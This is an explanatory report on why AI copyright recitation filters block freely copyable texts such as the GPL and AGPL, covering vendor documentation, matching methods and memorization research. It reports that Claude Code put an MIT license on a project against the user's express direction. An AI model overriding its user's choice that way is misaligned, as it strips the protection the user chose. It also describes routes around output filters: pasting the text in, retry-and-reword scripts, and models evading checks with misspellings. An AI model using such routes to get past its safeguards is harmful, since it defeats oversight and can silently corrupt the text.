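# Why AI copyright filters block licenses, laws, scripture and other text anyone may copy

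## What is a recitation filter, and how does it differ from a refusal?

In September 2025 a software developer asked Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, to add a file containing the GNU General Public License (GPL), version 3, to a project. The assistant tried to download the text and failed. When the model began to write it out directly, the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" appeared instead. *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, by the developer, mccoyb, adds that the assistant could create the file once the prompt contained the entire license.

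The GPL's opening lines permit anyone to copy and distribute the license word for word, and anyone who distributes software under it must include a copy. The error most likely came from a recitation filter, a check outside the model that stops or withholds output matching existing text. Several large AI vendors run one, mainly to keep their products from infringing copyright. Different vendors call it a recitation check, a content filter, duplicate detection or protected-material detection.

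### How a model comes to recite, and where the filter sits

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, including the user's request, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A license of several thousand words takes several thousand steps.

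Those probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, and after each prediction they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the actual token more likely. Most passages affect these numbers only slightly. But if a passage recurs thousands of times in identical form, the model can learn to give nearly all the probability to the original's next token at every step, and so reproduce the passage word for word. This ability is called memorization. License texts are obvious candidates for it because so many public software projects include a copy.

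When a model recites a text, it generates the words token by token and does not open a stored file. The tokens don't record which document they match or the terms on which its owner allows copying. To catch recited text, a company needs separate software that compares the output with a collection of existing text.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes filtering in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Separate classifiers check the prompt and the completion, which is the text the model generates. If the filter blocks the completion, an application that waits for the whole answer normally receives none of it, while one that streams the answer, showing each piece as it arrives, displays the text up to the point where the filter stepped in. If the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes through unchecked, with a note in the response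 data. In all of these cases, the model generates its text and has no role in the decision to block it.

It can be hard for users to tell which company's software blocked an output, let alone why. Cursor is a code editor that gives access to models from several companies. In early 2026, Chris Drake complained to its makers in *How to turn this off?* (2026) that the same Anthropic error kept halting ordinary work. One of the blocked outputs was a file named LICENSE.txt. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that the error came from Claude's "content safety filters". Drake answered that a license had nothing to do with safety, and guessed that Cursor had introduced the block. Someone later confirmed in the thread that the error came directly from Anthropic.

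### Filter blocks, refusals and quotation limits

With each answer, most services send developers a short code, which ordinary users don't see, giving the reason that generation ended. Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* lists the codes for its Gemini models, including STOP for a natural ending, MAX_TOKENS for an answer that reached its maximum length, SAFETY for possible safety violations and RECITATION for possible copyright violations. Azure OpenAI uses "stop", "length" and "content_filter". The last code covers both violent content and song lyrics, but Microsoft adds separate entries for protected text and protected code to the response data, so developers can tell which check fired.

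In a model refusal, by contrast, the model itself declines to reproduce a text, in a polite sentence or two that may include an offer to summarize it. The model generates this reply token by token, like any other answer, because its training or instructions made such a reply likely, and the surrounding software treats the answer as having ended normally.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires both layers in text-writing applications that companies build on Azure OpenAI. Under the Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over what the models produce. Since December 1, 2023, these companies have had to include a standing instruction that directs the model to avoid infringement and switch on the protected-material filter. The instruction can lead the model to refuse in words, while the filter can only pass, flag or stop finished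 text. Adding a list of permitted texts to the filter would therefore not help when the model declines to recite, and the filter could still stop the GPL even if the model were retrained to recite it on request.

Vendors' own terms blur the distinction. Anthropic's help page on the blocking error groups the two together as "refusals or errors". Its error reference for Claude Code does list them separately. "Output blocked by content filtering policy" means the output filter stopped a response in progress, while "Usage Policy refusal" means a check on the entire conversation found content that may break the company's rules. Anthropic warns that sending another message in the same session after a Usage Policy refusal will usually trigger it again.

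Users understandably confuse filter errors with refusals. In May 2026 freedomben, in *Claude claims the AGPLv3 license violates it's content policy*, described four failed attempts, across three projects, to add the AGPLv3, a relative of the GPL written for software that runs on servers. freedomben treats the error as a judgment of the license and suspects "an intentional decision" by Anthropic. But the message freedomben quotes is the filter's stock error, and it contains no opinion about the AGPL.

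The third source of confusion is quotation limits, which are rules about how much of a work may appear in an answer. A user may notice one only because the assistant quotes a line or two of a song and then starts paraphrasing. The limit can be set in the model's instructions or in the filter's threshold. Microsoft's documentation on protected text allows excerpts of up to 11 words from song lyrics and 200 characters from a news article. It also lists a refusal to share copyrighted content as acceptable output, so Microsoft's filter should let a model's refusal through.

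The cap on answer length is unrelated to any of this. It ends the text at a set number of tokens, whatever the text is, and Claude Code reports it with a separate error.

### What the vendors say their filters are for

Anthropic states the broadest aim. *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that the blocks "generally" arise from the company's efforts to stop people using Claude to "replicate or regurgitate pre-existing materials", because Claude's purpose is to generate new content and ideas. Anthropic says the blocks do not reflect its judgment about the propriety of any content. Taken literally, its aim covers the GPL as much as a current bestseller, since both already exist. The company mentions copyright only as a second point, noting that its terms forbid infringement and warning that users who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted content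 may lose their accounts. It also concedes that the filter blocks people who are not trying to replicate anything, and calls this frustrating.

The word "generally" leaves room for other causes, so the error message alone does not prove that a recitation filter fired. The GPL case from 2025 offers slightly more evidence. The license got through after the developer pasted it in, which fits a check on copying better than a check on content, since a content filter would be expected to block the same text either way. But this is one report of one success, which is too little to support a theory of how the filter works.

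Google explains the RECITATION code differently from page to page. Its definition of the code refers to output that "potentially contains copyright violations", while the *Troubleshooting guide* for the Gemini API, which outside developers use to access Google's models, says only that the output "may resemble certain data". For its cloud products, Google says Gemini is meant to generate original content and "not replicate existing content at length". When those products do quote a web page at length, they cite it, and for code the citation may name an open-source license. Google's *Generative Code Assistance* repeats this aim and leaves license compliance to the user. A long verbatim passage can therefore lead to a citation in one Google product and end the response in another. In June 2026, Daniel, a developer whose application handles legal documents, asked on Google's forum whether the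 check could be disabled or tuned, and whether a high rate of RECITATION stops might count against the account.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, lets individual subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant set "Suggestions matching public code" to "Block" or "Allow". GitHub says that on "Block", Copilot withholds suggestions that match or nearly match public code, and on "Allow", it shows them with links to the repositories where the same code appears. Some Copilot products have no "Block" option, and people who get Copilot through an employer inherit the employer's setting.

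GitHub presented the linking feature as a way to help developers make informed choices by showing them where code came from and under what license. The announcement also contains a commercial reason. GitHub promises to cover customers against legal claims if they block matches, and it extended that promise to business customers who allow matches, provided they comply with the licenses Copilot cites.

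Microsoft comes closest to stating a purely legal purpose. Its protected-material service, which is on by default for text and code, is meant to prevent output that closely matches copyrighted text or code. Microsoft says the service should help customers comply with intellectual property law, produce original content and protect their reputation.

### What they do not disclose

To predict whether a filter will block a text, a user would need to know what is in the match index (the stored text that the software compares output against), how close a match has to be, and which texts are exempt. GitHub and Microsoft disclose some of this, but Anthropic and Google include almost none of it when they explain their filters to users.

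| Filter | Match index | Threshold | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, output filter | Not disclosed; "pre-existing materials" | Not disclosed | None stated |
| Google, RECITATION | Not disclosed; "certain data" | Not disclosed | None stated |
| GitHub, public code setting | All public repositories on GitHub.com, refreshed every few months | About 150 characters, counting the surrounding code; "near match" is undefined | None stated |
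| Microsoft, protected text | Lyrics, recipes, news and the site WebMD; no list of works | Over 11 words of lyrics; over 200 characters of news or WebMD; 40 characters of a recipe's stories or creative descriptions | Public-domain songs and news; ingredient lists and basic cooking steps |
| Microsoft, protected code | GitHub repositories, only up to April 6, 2023 | Not stated | None stated |

GitHub's entry in the last column is blank, even though the company has relevant information. When a user allows matches, Copilot logs the files that contain the same code and the name of the license, if it found one. But as GitHub describes it, the "Block" setting doesn't use the license and blocks any match, whether the code's owner forbids copying or invites it. GitHub says matches make up less than one percent of suggestions, but that figure doesn't separate out code that the user was free to copy.

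Microsoft is the only one of the four whose documentation includes a public-domain exception. It does not explain how the software determines that a song's copyright has expired. Owners of text can file a request to have their material protected, but the documentation offers no corresponding form for reporting that a text is free to copy.

### Wrong blocks

Freely reusable text is text that the person asking may lawfully copy word for word, either because it is in the public domain (no copyright protects it in the country concerned) or because its owner permits the copying. Shakespeare's plays are in the public domain. The GPL is under copyright, but its owner, the Free Software Foundation, lets everyone make verbatim copies. The term excludes short quotations from protected works. The law often allows those too, but that depends on what the quotation is for, so no list of texts could settle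 it in advance.

A wrong block is one that stops freely reusable text. When a filter blocks the GPL, it has correctly detected that the output matches an existing document nearly word for word. The mistake is treating that match as if it meant that copying would infringe. Infringement depends on who wrote the text, when, in which country, and what permission the owner gave, and none of that can be determined by comparing characters. Blocking the GPL might not count as a mistake under Anthropic's stated aim, since the license is pre-existing material, but it counts as one here because this report judges blocks by the law.

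Filters can also make the more familiar mistake of flagging original writing that happens to resemble something in the index. Better matching would fix that, but it would not stop filters from blocking the GPL, which a more accurate matcher would recognize more reliably.

A filter can detect a match without blocking it. In a sample response for Azure, Microsoft shows generated code marked as "detected" but not as "filtered", together with the address of the matching file and the name of its license.

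## How does the matching work, and why does it catch the texts people copy most?

GitHub (2023) gave Copilot's filter 10 to 20 milliseconds to compare each suggestion with an index of billions of files. No software can read billions of files that fast, so the vendor does most of the processing beforehand. It cuts the existing text into short overlapping pieces, converts each piece into a number and stores the numbers. The filter can then check a new text by looking up a few hundred numbers. Vendors publish little about their procedures, so the clearest accounts of the method come from research papers.

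### From text to match

The software first normalizes the text by removing differences that shouldn't count. In a study of its employees' use of Copilot, GitHub (2021) ignored tabs, spaces and line breaks, because changing the indentation of a quotation doesn't stop it from being one. A copy of the MIT license with different line breaks would therefore still match the original.

Next, the software slides a window along the normalized text. A 150-character window covers characters 1 to 150, then 2 to 151, and so on to the end. Copilot's 150-character threshold is roughly 25 to 30 English words. It also ignores whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* of its linking feature. The surrounding code counts toward the threshold, so a short completion can trip the filter by finishing a passage that the user began.

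A shorter window catches more copied passages but also more stock phrases that nobody owns. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a window of ten tokens, which they called very conservative. That window stopped their models from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog."

The software then hashes each window, which means it turns the text into a number of fixed size. The same text always gives the same number, and changing a single character gives an unrelated one. The vendor has already hashed the windows of the existing text in the same way, so the filter only has to check whether each new number is in the match index.

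When the filter finds a match, it can block the output, let it through with a citation, or have the model try again. Ippolito and colleagues use the term "retroactive censoring" for rejecting a finished output and rerunning the model until one passes. They point out that the user may get nothing if the model assigns too high a probability to a memorized passage. A request for a license is likely to end that way, because the model has learned one wording and will keep producing it.

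### Checking every token

Memorization-free decoding, introduced by Ippolito and colleagues, checks the text as the model writes it. Before adding a token, the software looks up the ten-token run that the token would complete. If that run is in the index, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks another. It needs only one lookup per candidate token because it has already checked the earlier runs.

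The researchers tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They gave the models the openings of 30,000 passages from the Pile. The largest model continued more than 12,000 of them exactly without the check, but only four with it. Those four recurred too rarely in the Pile to be in the index. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens.

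The models often got past the check with a misspelling, a changed punctuation mark or "&" in place of "and", so a developer who asked for the GPL could receive a text that looks like the GPL but contains scattered errors. For a license, this would be worse than a block, because a developer will notice a missing license but may not notice an altered one. Any exact matching also misses copies that change the wording but keep the substance.

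### The Bloom filter and accidental hits

Storing every run in a large collection takes a lot of memory. Ippolito and colleagues saved space with a Bloom filter, which can test whether an item belongs to a set without storing the item.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a window, the software computes several hashes of it, each of which gives one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a window, it computes the same positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the window is definitely not in the index. If all of them are 1, the window is probably there, but other windows may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes reports a match for a window that nobody added.

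The designer chooses the rate of these false hits, *p*, and pays for a lower rate with memory:

bits per window ≈ 1.44 × log₂(1/*p*)

The formula follows from a Bloom filter using its space best when half of its bits are 1. For a window that isn't in the index, each position checked then has a one-half chance of holding a 1, and the chance that all *k* positions do is (1/2)ᵏ. Getting that chance down to *p* takes *k* = log₂(1/*p*) hashes. Keeping the row half full takes *k*/ln 2, or about 1.44*k*, bits per window. It would take 2*k* if every hash set a new bit, but some hashes land on bits that are already 1.

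Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-hit rate of 1 percent, which requires seven hashes and about 9.6 bits for each ten-token run. An index of every such run in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only the runs that recur cut this to 1.6 gigabytes. One processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

One percent sounds low, but it applies to each window separately, and even a short text has hundreds of them. An MIT license of about 1,070 characters has 1,070 − 150 + 1 = 921 windows of 150 characters. Suppose that the license is not in the index at all, so that any hit is an accident:

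| False-hit rate per window | Hashes | Bits per window | Expected accidental hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 99.99 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 19.2 | 0.09 | 8.8 percent |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 28.8 | 0.0009 | 0.09 percent |

At 1 percent, an accidental hit is almost certain. At one in a million, about one such license in 1,100 would suffer one, and the index would need only three times as much memory. (Ignoring whitespace would shorten the license and lower the chances a little.)

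The researchers' own results show the same effect. They ran the reference answers from several standard tests through their filter to see how many a model could no longer give word for word. Among summaries of scientific papers from one collection, 86.8 percent contained at least one hit, but only 1.38 percent of the ten-token runs in them were hits, barely more than the 1 percent expected by chance. For summaries of US legislation, the figures were 88.6 percent and 3.0 percent. About two-thirds of the hits on legislation were therefore probably real, and the examples include the names of statutes, such as the "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". A 1 percent rate of false hits was acceptable to the researchers because each one changed only a single token, but it would be too high for a filter that withholds the whole answer at the first hit.

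Vendors can make accidental hits negligible by using more memory or by comparing the text itself after each hit. GitHub and Microsoft need more than a Bloom filter anyway, because they show users the address of the matching file, which a Bloom filter doesn't store. So when a competently built filter blocks the GPL, it has almost certainly found a true match.

### What outsiders learned about OpenAI's filter

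Outsiders began scrutinizing OpenAI's filter after *The New York Times* sued the company in December 2023 over its use of the newspaper's articles. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) tried to make models from several companies recite three sets of *Times* articles: 99 from the lawsuit, 100 older articles chosen arbitrarily, and 90 published after the models' training had ended.

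Freeman and colleagues found a simple test for the filter, which was to ask a GPT model to repeat a passage they had typed in. If the filter blocked the passage, the answer came back much more slowly or not at all, and the stop code in the response confirmed the block. Drawing partly on earlier research, they inferred that OpenAI was using a Bloom filter together with suffix arrays. A suffix array is a sorted list of every position in a collection of text, which lets software find where a passage of any length occurs. The Bloom filter would quickly clear most of the text, and the suffix array would confirm the remaining hits. The researchers compare the system to memorization-free decoding, but they describe it as withholding output from the user, which is closer to retroactive censoring.

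OpenAI had evidently left some *Times* articles out of the index and included material from elsewhere. The filter did not block a *Times* article about Israel's COVID-19 vaccinations, but it did block parts of *Francesco*, a documentary by Evgeny Afineevsky, that no *Times* article had quoted word for word. The tests could not show how OpenAI chose what to include. These results date from 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the filter since.

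The repetition test also shows that this filter ignored where the model got the words, since it blocked text the user had just supplied. Anthropic's filter may work differently, if the one reported success with a pasted GPL is typical.

### Why the most copied texts are hit hardest

Freeman and colleagues' strongest attempt to make GPT-4 recite articles was refused or blocked for 69 percent of the lawsuit articles, 4 percent of the arbitrary ones and none of the new ones. They attribute the high rate of memorization among the lawsuit articles to how often those articles were republished. Few news stories, however, are copied nearly as often as a software license.

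Language models are more likely to memorize a passage the more often it appears in their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times in their training data, the Pile. They counted a passage as memorized if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Fifty tokens averaged 127 characters, slightly less than one of GitHub's windows. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, and each doubling of the number of copies raised the share memorized by roughly the same number of percentage points. The passages that models of every size had memorized were mostly unconventional texts, such as code snippets and open-source licenses.

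A tenfold increase in model size also raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. A long license could therefore become easier to recite as it goes on, because each paragraph the model writes becomes context for the next. This effect may have a limit, since Freeman and colleagues found that recitation of news articles peaked with prompts of 100 to 200 tokens.

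Models complete much-copied passages mostly because they saw the text in training, rather than because it is easier to predict than other text. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Hubble*. They assigned passages at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, then trained models from scratch. More copies led to more memorization. Larger models needed fewer copies, and the effect was weaker when the same copies made up a smaller share of the data. When passages were inserted equally often, the models memorized those from popular books on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, only slightly better than those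 from obscure ones. This suggests that the GPL's many copies matter more than its fame. Later papers treat the effect of repetition as established. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition "one of the clearest predictors of memorization", and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) ranks it among the strongest factors.

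Many developers remove duplicates from their training data, but this helps least with the most copied texts. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it cut memorization from 3.6 to 1.2 percent for passages with fewer than 35 copies. Beyond about 100 copies it made no difference, probably because it missed near-duplicates. GitHub found in a 2021 study that the text of the GPL had appeared more than 700,000 times in Copilot's training.

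*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows how hard such texts are to remove. The researchers found that a small open model had memorized many documents, especially licenses. One was the standard notice that programmers put at the top of files under the Apache License. The researchers then removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data and trained the model again. It still completed more than 60 percent of the sequences word for word. Near-copies probably explain this, since the Apache notice appears in many files with only the year or the owner's name changed.

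A comparison by Ippolito and colleagues suggests how far licenses stand out from other well-known texts. They gave two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the first 100 words of each document and compared the next 50 words with the original, allowing for small differences:

| Type of text | Documents | Recited by original GPT-3 | Recited by second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source licenses | 42 | 23 (55%) | 30 (71%) |
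| Famous speeches | 100 | 20 (20%) | 12 (12%) |
| Openings of novels | 77 | 9 (12%) | 7 (9%) |
| Famous monologues | 60 | 3 (5%) | 4 (7%) |

GPT-3 is old, and 42 licenses is a small sample, but the gap is wide in both versions.

Developers can train a model not to memorize. *Apertus* (2025) describes models trained with Goldfish Loss, a method that skips selected tokens during training so that the model never learns to predict a whole passage. The models showed no word-for-word memorization of Gutenberg passages repeated up to 128 times, but a popular license has far more copies than that. If the method did work on licenses, the filter would have nothing to block, but only because the model could no longer produce the correct text. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on memorization, counts the ability to quote among the benefits of memorization.

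Text that is copied often is also more likely to be in the match index. To save memory, Ippolito and colleagues kept only runs of text that recur, because models are most likely to recite those. Such an index would leave out an essay posted on a single web page but would certainly include the GPL. GitHub's index of public repositories must also contain a great many license files.

Asking for a license in a new file makes a match even more likely. GitHub found that Copilot recites most when it has little context, typically at the start of a file. In one case, it suggested starting an empty file with the GPL. A new file named LICENSE is also empty, and its name strongly suggests what should go in it. The model can't avoid the match by rephrasing, as it could when summarizing a news story, because a correct copy of the MIT license has only one wording.

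### Why a match does not establish infringement

The match index records that a text exists and, in some systems, where it appears, but not who may copy it. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not distinguish between exposing private information and perfectly quoting a presidential speech.

Many true matches are not quotations in the ordinary sense. In the 2021 study, GitHub checked 453,780 Python code suggestions and found 473 that overlapped substantially with the training data. It removed near-repeats, sorted the remaining 185 by hand, and judged only 41 to be recitations. The other 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or the obvious way to do a common task.

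Adding license information to the index would help less than it might seem. GitHub reports that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licenses. One conventional line for starting an application with React, a popular toolkit for web pages, appears in thousands of files under many licenses. In a sample of Copilot's log from GitHub, one match for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise, is in a repository under the GPL. That label shows how the repository's owner licensed the project, but not who first wrote those lines or whether anyone can own them.

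*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that under US law, an output infringes only if it meets three conditions. The material must be original expression that copyright protects, which excludes facts, ideas and anything in the public domain. There must be copying in the legal sense, which requires access to the original and substantial similarity to its protected parts. And no exception, such as fair use, can apply. Before comparing two works, courts set aside whatever is unprotected, a step called filtration.

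They conclude from this that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. Models often memorize generic, functional or weakly protected material, and a model can infringe without repeating any particular work, for instance by drawing a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that appears nowhere in its training data.

They mainly criticize research that treats a model's ability to reproduce training data as a sign of infringement, and they want researchers to judge the outputs instead. A recitation filter already judges outputs, so part of their criticism doesn't apply to it. But it tests only for literal similarity, which is one part of the second condition. If a model recites *Hamlet*, the filter finds a perfect match, even though the first condition isn't met because the play is in the public domain.

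The argument applies less well to the GPL. The GPL is original expression and the copy is exact, but the copying is lawful because the owner permits it, not because of an exception such as fair use. Permission is the condition that matters most for licenses, and Haviv and colleagues do not list it among their conditions, although they describe copyright as a control on "unauthorized" reproduction.

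Matching works badly for text that anyone may copy, but it is useful evidence for some other works. Haviv and colleagues distinguish "thick" protection, which covers a novel's characters and plot as well as its words, from "thin" protection, which covers little beyond near-exact copying. News articles that mainly report facts get thin protection, so a long word-for-word match is close to the right test for a recent article.

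A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it, and a German court took a similar view in a case against OpenAI by GEMA, a music rights society. Haviv and colleagues disagree, and limit their analysis to US law. The dispute matters a great deal for whether companies may distribute their models, but much less for whether filters block text wrongly. As Hartmann and colleagues note, an output filter hides memorized text without removing it from the model. Blocking the GPL would therefore not make an unlawful model lawful, and the license would be free to copy on either view.

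A block does not show that the model memorized the text, let alone that anyone infringed copyright. In a test by Freeman and colleagues, the filter also blocked the model from repeating a passage the user had just typed in. This result weakens their claim that a content filter is "an implicit admission" that the model is producing output that violates copyright.

A vendor also can't use the number of copies to identify text that is free to copy. Haviv and colleagues suggest that wide repetition can be a sign of generic, unprotected material, but that popularity alone does not end protection. The GPL has spread because its owner allows copying, but the *Times* sued over articles that had also spread widely.

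## Which software licenses have been blocked, and what explains the pattern?

Programmers who publish code for others to use normally state the terms in a file named LICENSE. Permissive licenses, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, allow almost any reuse as long as certain notices stay with the code. Copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to put it under the same license. Most of the complaints about Claude concern copyleft licenses. Length explains the known cases better than the policy against copyleft that some users suspect, because Claude has trouble with long licenses and not with short ones.

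### Why the wording has to be exact

The MIT license's only condition is that its copyright notice and permission text be included in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". BSD licenses have a similar condition for source code. Anyone who ships only the compiled program must reproduce the notice, the conditions and the disclaimer in the documentation or other materials that come with it. Apache 2.0 requires distributors to give each recipient a copy of the license, keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, mark the files they changed, and pass on the credits in a file named NOTICE if the original has one.

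The GPL must also travel with the program. Anyone may copy the license text, "but changing it is not allowed".

Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, a US appeals court ruling on Copilot, lists attribution among the most common conditions of open-source licenses. Miller explains that attribution means including a copy of the license, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code. For a commercial product, this can require a long list. Net Feasa's *Third Party Software Acknowledgements* lists the outside libraries in a product, including body-parser 1.20.3 and call-bind 1.0.7, and refers readers to an appendix for the license text of each MIT-licensed library. People hand clerical jobs like compiling this list to AI assistants.

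A paraphrase can't replace a license's text, because licenses depend on defined terms. SPDX's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0*, a reference copy of the AGPL, defines "System Libraries" partly through another defined term, "Major Component", which means an essential part of the operating system, such as the kernel or window system. A company that distributes a compiled AGPL program must supply the source code but may leave out the system libraries. Changing a few words of the definition could change how much code the company has to supply.

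The MIT and BSD licenses don't require developers who release only their own code to include a notice. These developers still need the exact license text because it tells everyone else what they may do with the code.

A license text and the code it covers are separate works, usually with separate owners. The Free Software Foundation owns the wording of the GPL, while programmers own the programs they write and release under it. Copying the license file copies none of the program, and it doesn't place the copier under copyleft, because those duties come with the program. Infringement can occur when an assistant reproduces a function from a GPL program without the license and the user distributes the result. Blocking the license file therefore protects no programmer's code, and it can make infringement more likely by withholding a document that users must include.

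### What users of Claude Code and Cursor reported

In the GPL case that mccoyb reported in September 2025, the download failed because the GNU project's server rejected it with code 429 ("too many requests"), not because of the filter. The filter's own error was labeled "API Error: 400", with the type "invalid_request_error". Code 400 normally means that the developer sent a faulty request, but this request was valid, since it worked once the prompt contained the license.

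Claude writes the MIT license without difficulty, which is evidence against one guess about why other licenses are blocked. Someone who replied to mccoyb guessed that Anthropic had deliberately stopped Claude from writing licenses so that no client would relicense a whole product by accident. Another commenter recalled that Claude Code had once tried to put an MIT license on a proprietary project. If Anthropic wanted to prevent such accidents, MIT should be among the first licenses blocked, since it would let anyone reuse the product with few conditions.

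In early January 2026, Chris Drake ran into the same error while using Claude Opus 4.5 in Cursor, which displayed it as "Bad request. Output blocked by content filtering policy". The blocked license was probably Apache 2.0, a permissive license. Drake didn't name it, but the LICENSE.txt file attached to *How to turn this off?* was 11.1 KB, the size of the standard Apache 2.0 text, and no other license discussed in this section is within 2 KB of that.

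Drake had noticed that the blocks came when the assistant was writing something that "would make more sense to be copied from somewhere", which aptly describes what a recitation filter catches. After someone on the forum suggested looking for a workaround, Drake thought of a script that would respond to each block by telling the model to reword the text and try again. With a license, that would carry the same risk as memorization-free decoding, that the text is altered and nobody notices.

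The AGPL reports also go back to January 2026, when mickdarling posted a link on Hacker News to issue 12705 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, under the title "Claude Code Unable to generate a AGPLv3 license due to content filtering policy". In the comments, which frontpage reproduces, mickdarling describes the same failure on several projects, both when creating the license and when modifying it. mickdarling says Claude Code had no trouble with the MIT license, and had even inserted one "against my express direction instead of the AGPL license".

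That substitution does more damage than a block. The AGPL requires anyone who runs a modified version as a network service to offer its users the source code, while MIT lets a company keep its changes secret. A developer who overlooked the swap would lose the protection they chose the AGPL for.

The AGPL failures that freedomben reported in May 2026 produced the same error. The post cites issue 12705 and mentions a complaint freedomben made about a month earlier. So the problem had lasted at least four months after users first raised it publicly.

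### A test of 13 licenses

All of these reports come from people who happened to hit the error, and only mickdarling mentions a license that wasn't blocked. In June 2026 a Reddit user, Consistent-Aspect979, ran a more systematic test, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the word-for-word text of 13 licenses. The details come from two AI-generated summaries of the post. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* reproduces the title and opening lines, where the user describes trying to put the AGPL on a project. gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses* lists the results and mentions 12 links to the conversations, one fewer than the number of licenses.

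The second summary's headline implies nine blocked licenses, but its text lists eight. It wrongly calls Apache 2.0 a copyleft license and states, without describing any test, that OpenAI blocks the GPL but allows Apache 2.0. Its list of results is specific enough to be useful, but its explanations are guesses.

The table sets the results beside each license's type and approximate length, from shortest to longest.

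| License | Type | Characters, approximate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTFPL | Permissive | 500 | Reproduced |
| MIT | Permissive | 1,100 | Reproduced |
| Unlicense | Public-domain dedication | 1,200 | Reproduced |
| BSD-2 | Permissive | 1,300 | Reproduced |
| BSD-3 | Permissive | 1,500 | Reproduced |
| BSL (Business Source License) | Source-available; limits production use until a set date | 4,000 | Withheld |
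| Apache 2.0 | Permissive | 11,400 | Withheld |
| EPL-2.0 (Eclipse) | Copyleft, limited | 14,200 | Withheld |
| MPL-2.0 (Mozilla) | Copyleft, file by file | 16,700 | Withheld |
| LGPL-2.1 | Copyleft, for libraries | 26,500 | Withheld |
| SSPL (Server Side Public License) | Source-available, with copyleft terms | 30,600 | Withheld |
| AGPL-3 | Copyleft | 34,500 | Withheld |
| GPL-3 | Copyleft | 35,100 | Withheld |

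Copies vary a little in length with line breaks and the names filled in. Castopod, a podcast-hosting program, distributes a license file of 33.5 KiB, or about 34,300 characters, which is close to the figure for the AGPL.

### Copyleft or length?

The Reddit user suspected that Anthropic blocks licenses that prevent commercial use. That explanation fits only the Business Source License, which by default prohibits using the software in production. The SSPL places heavy demands on companies that sell the software as a service. The other six withheld licenses all allow commercial use, and the GPL explicitly permits charging for copies.

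Hostility to copyleft fits better, since six of the eight withheld licenses have copyleft terms and none of the five reproduced ones does. gentic.news suggests that reproducing a copyleft license might count as distributing it and bind Anthropic to its terms. This confuses the license text with the code, since printing the GPL puts nothing under the GPL. Hostility to copyleft also fails to explain the withholding of Apache 2.0, a permissive license that a great many companies use. gentic.news proposes that Apache 2.0 is withheld because it contains a patent grant, but that grant comes from the people who contribute code to a project, so a company that prints the license text gives away no patents.

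Length fits all 13 results. Claude reproduced every license of up to about 1,500 characters and none of 4,000 or more. If the five successes had fallen on the 13 licenses at random, the chance that they would be exactly the five shortest is 1 in 1,287. Luck is therefore very unlikely, but copyleft could still explain the pattern, because permissive licenses also tend to be short. The two explanations predict different results only for Apache 2.0 and the Business Source License, which are long but not copyleft in the usual sense. Drake's 11.1 KB file matters because it is probably a second case of Claude failing to deliver Apache 2.0, in a different product and with a different model.

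The name BSL is ambiguous. In the standard list of short license names, BSL-1.0 is the Boost Software License, a permissive text of about 1,300 characters. If the Reddit user meant that one, Claude withheld a license shorter than BSD-3, and neither length nor copyleft explains all the results. gentic.news takes BSL to mean the Business Source License, which makes sense in a post about licenses that restrict commercial use.

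Length can't be the whole cause, because coding assistants routinely write original files much longer than the GPL. If length matters, it must do so in combination with matching, and it is not obvious how. GitHub's 150-character threshold would catch the MIT license, which is seven times as long. If Anthropic's filter allows short licenses, it must either require a much longer match than Copilot's or exempt those licenses. The number of copies doesn't explain the pattern either. MIT is one of the most widely copied licenses, so the model should have memorized it at least as well as the Eclipse license, and a match index is at least as likely to contain it.

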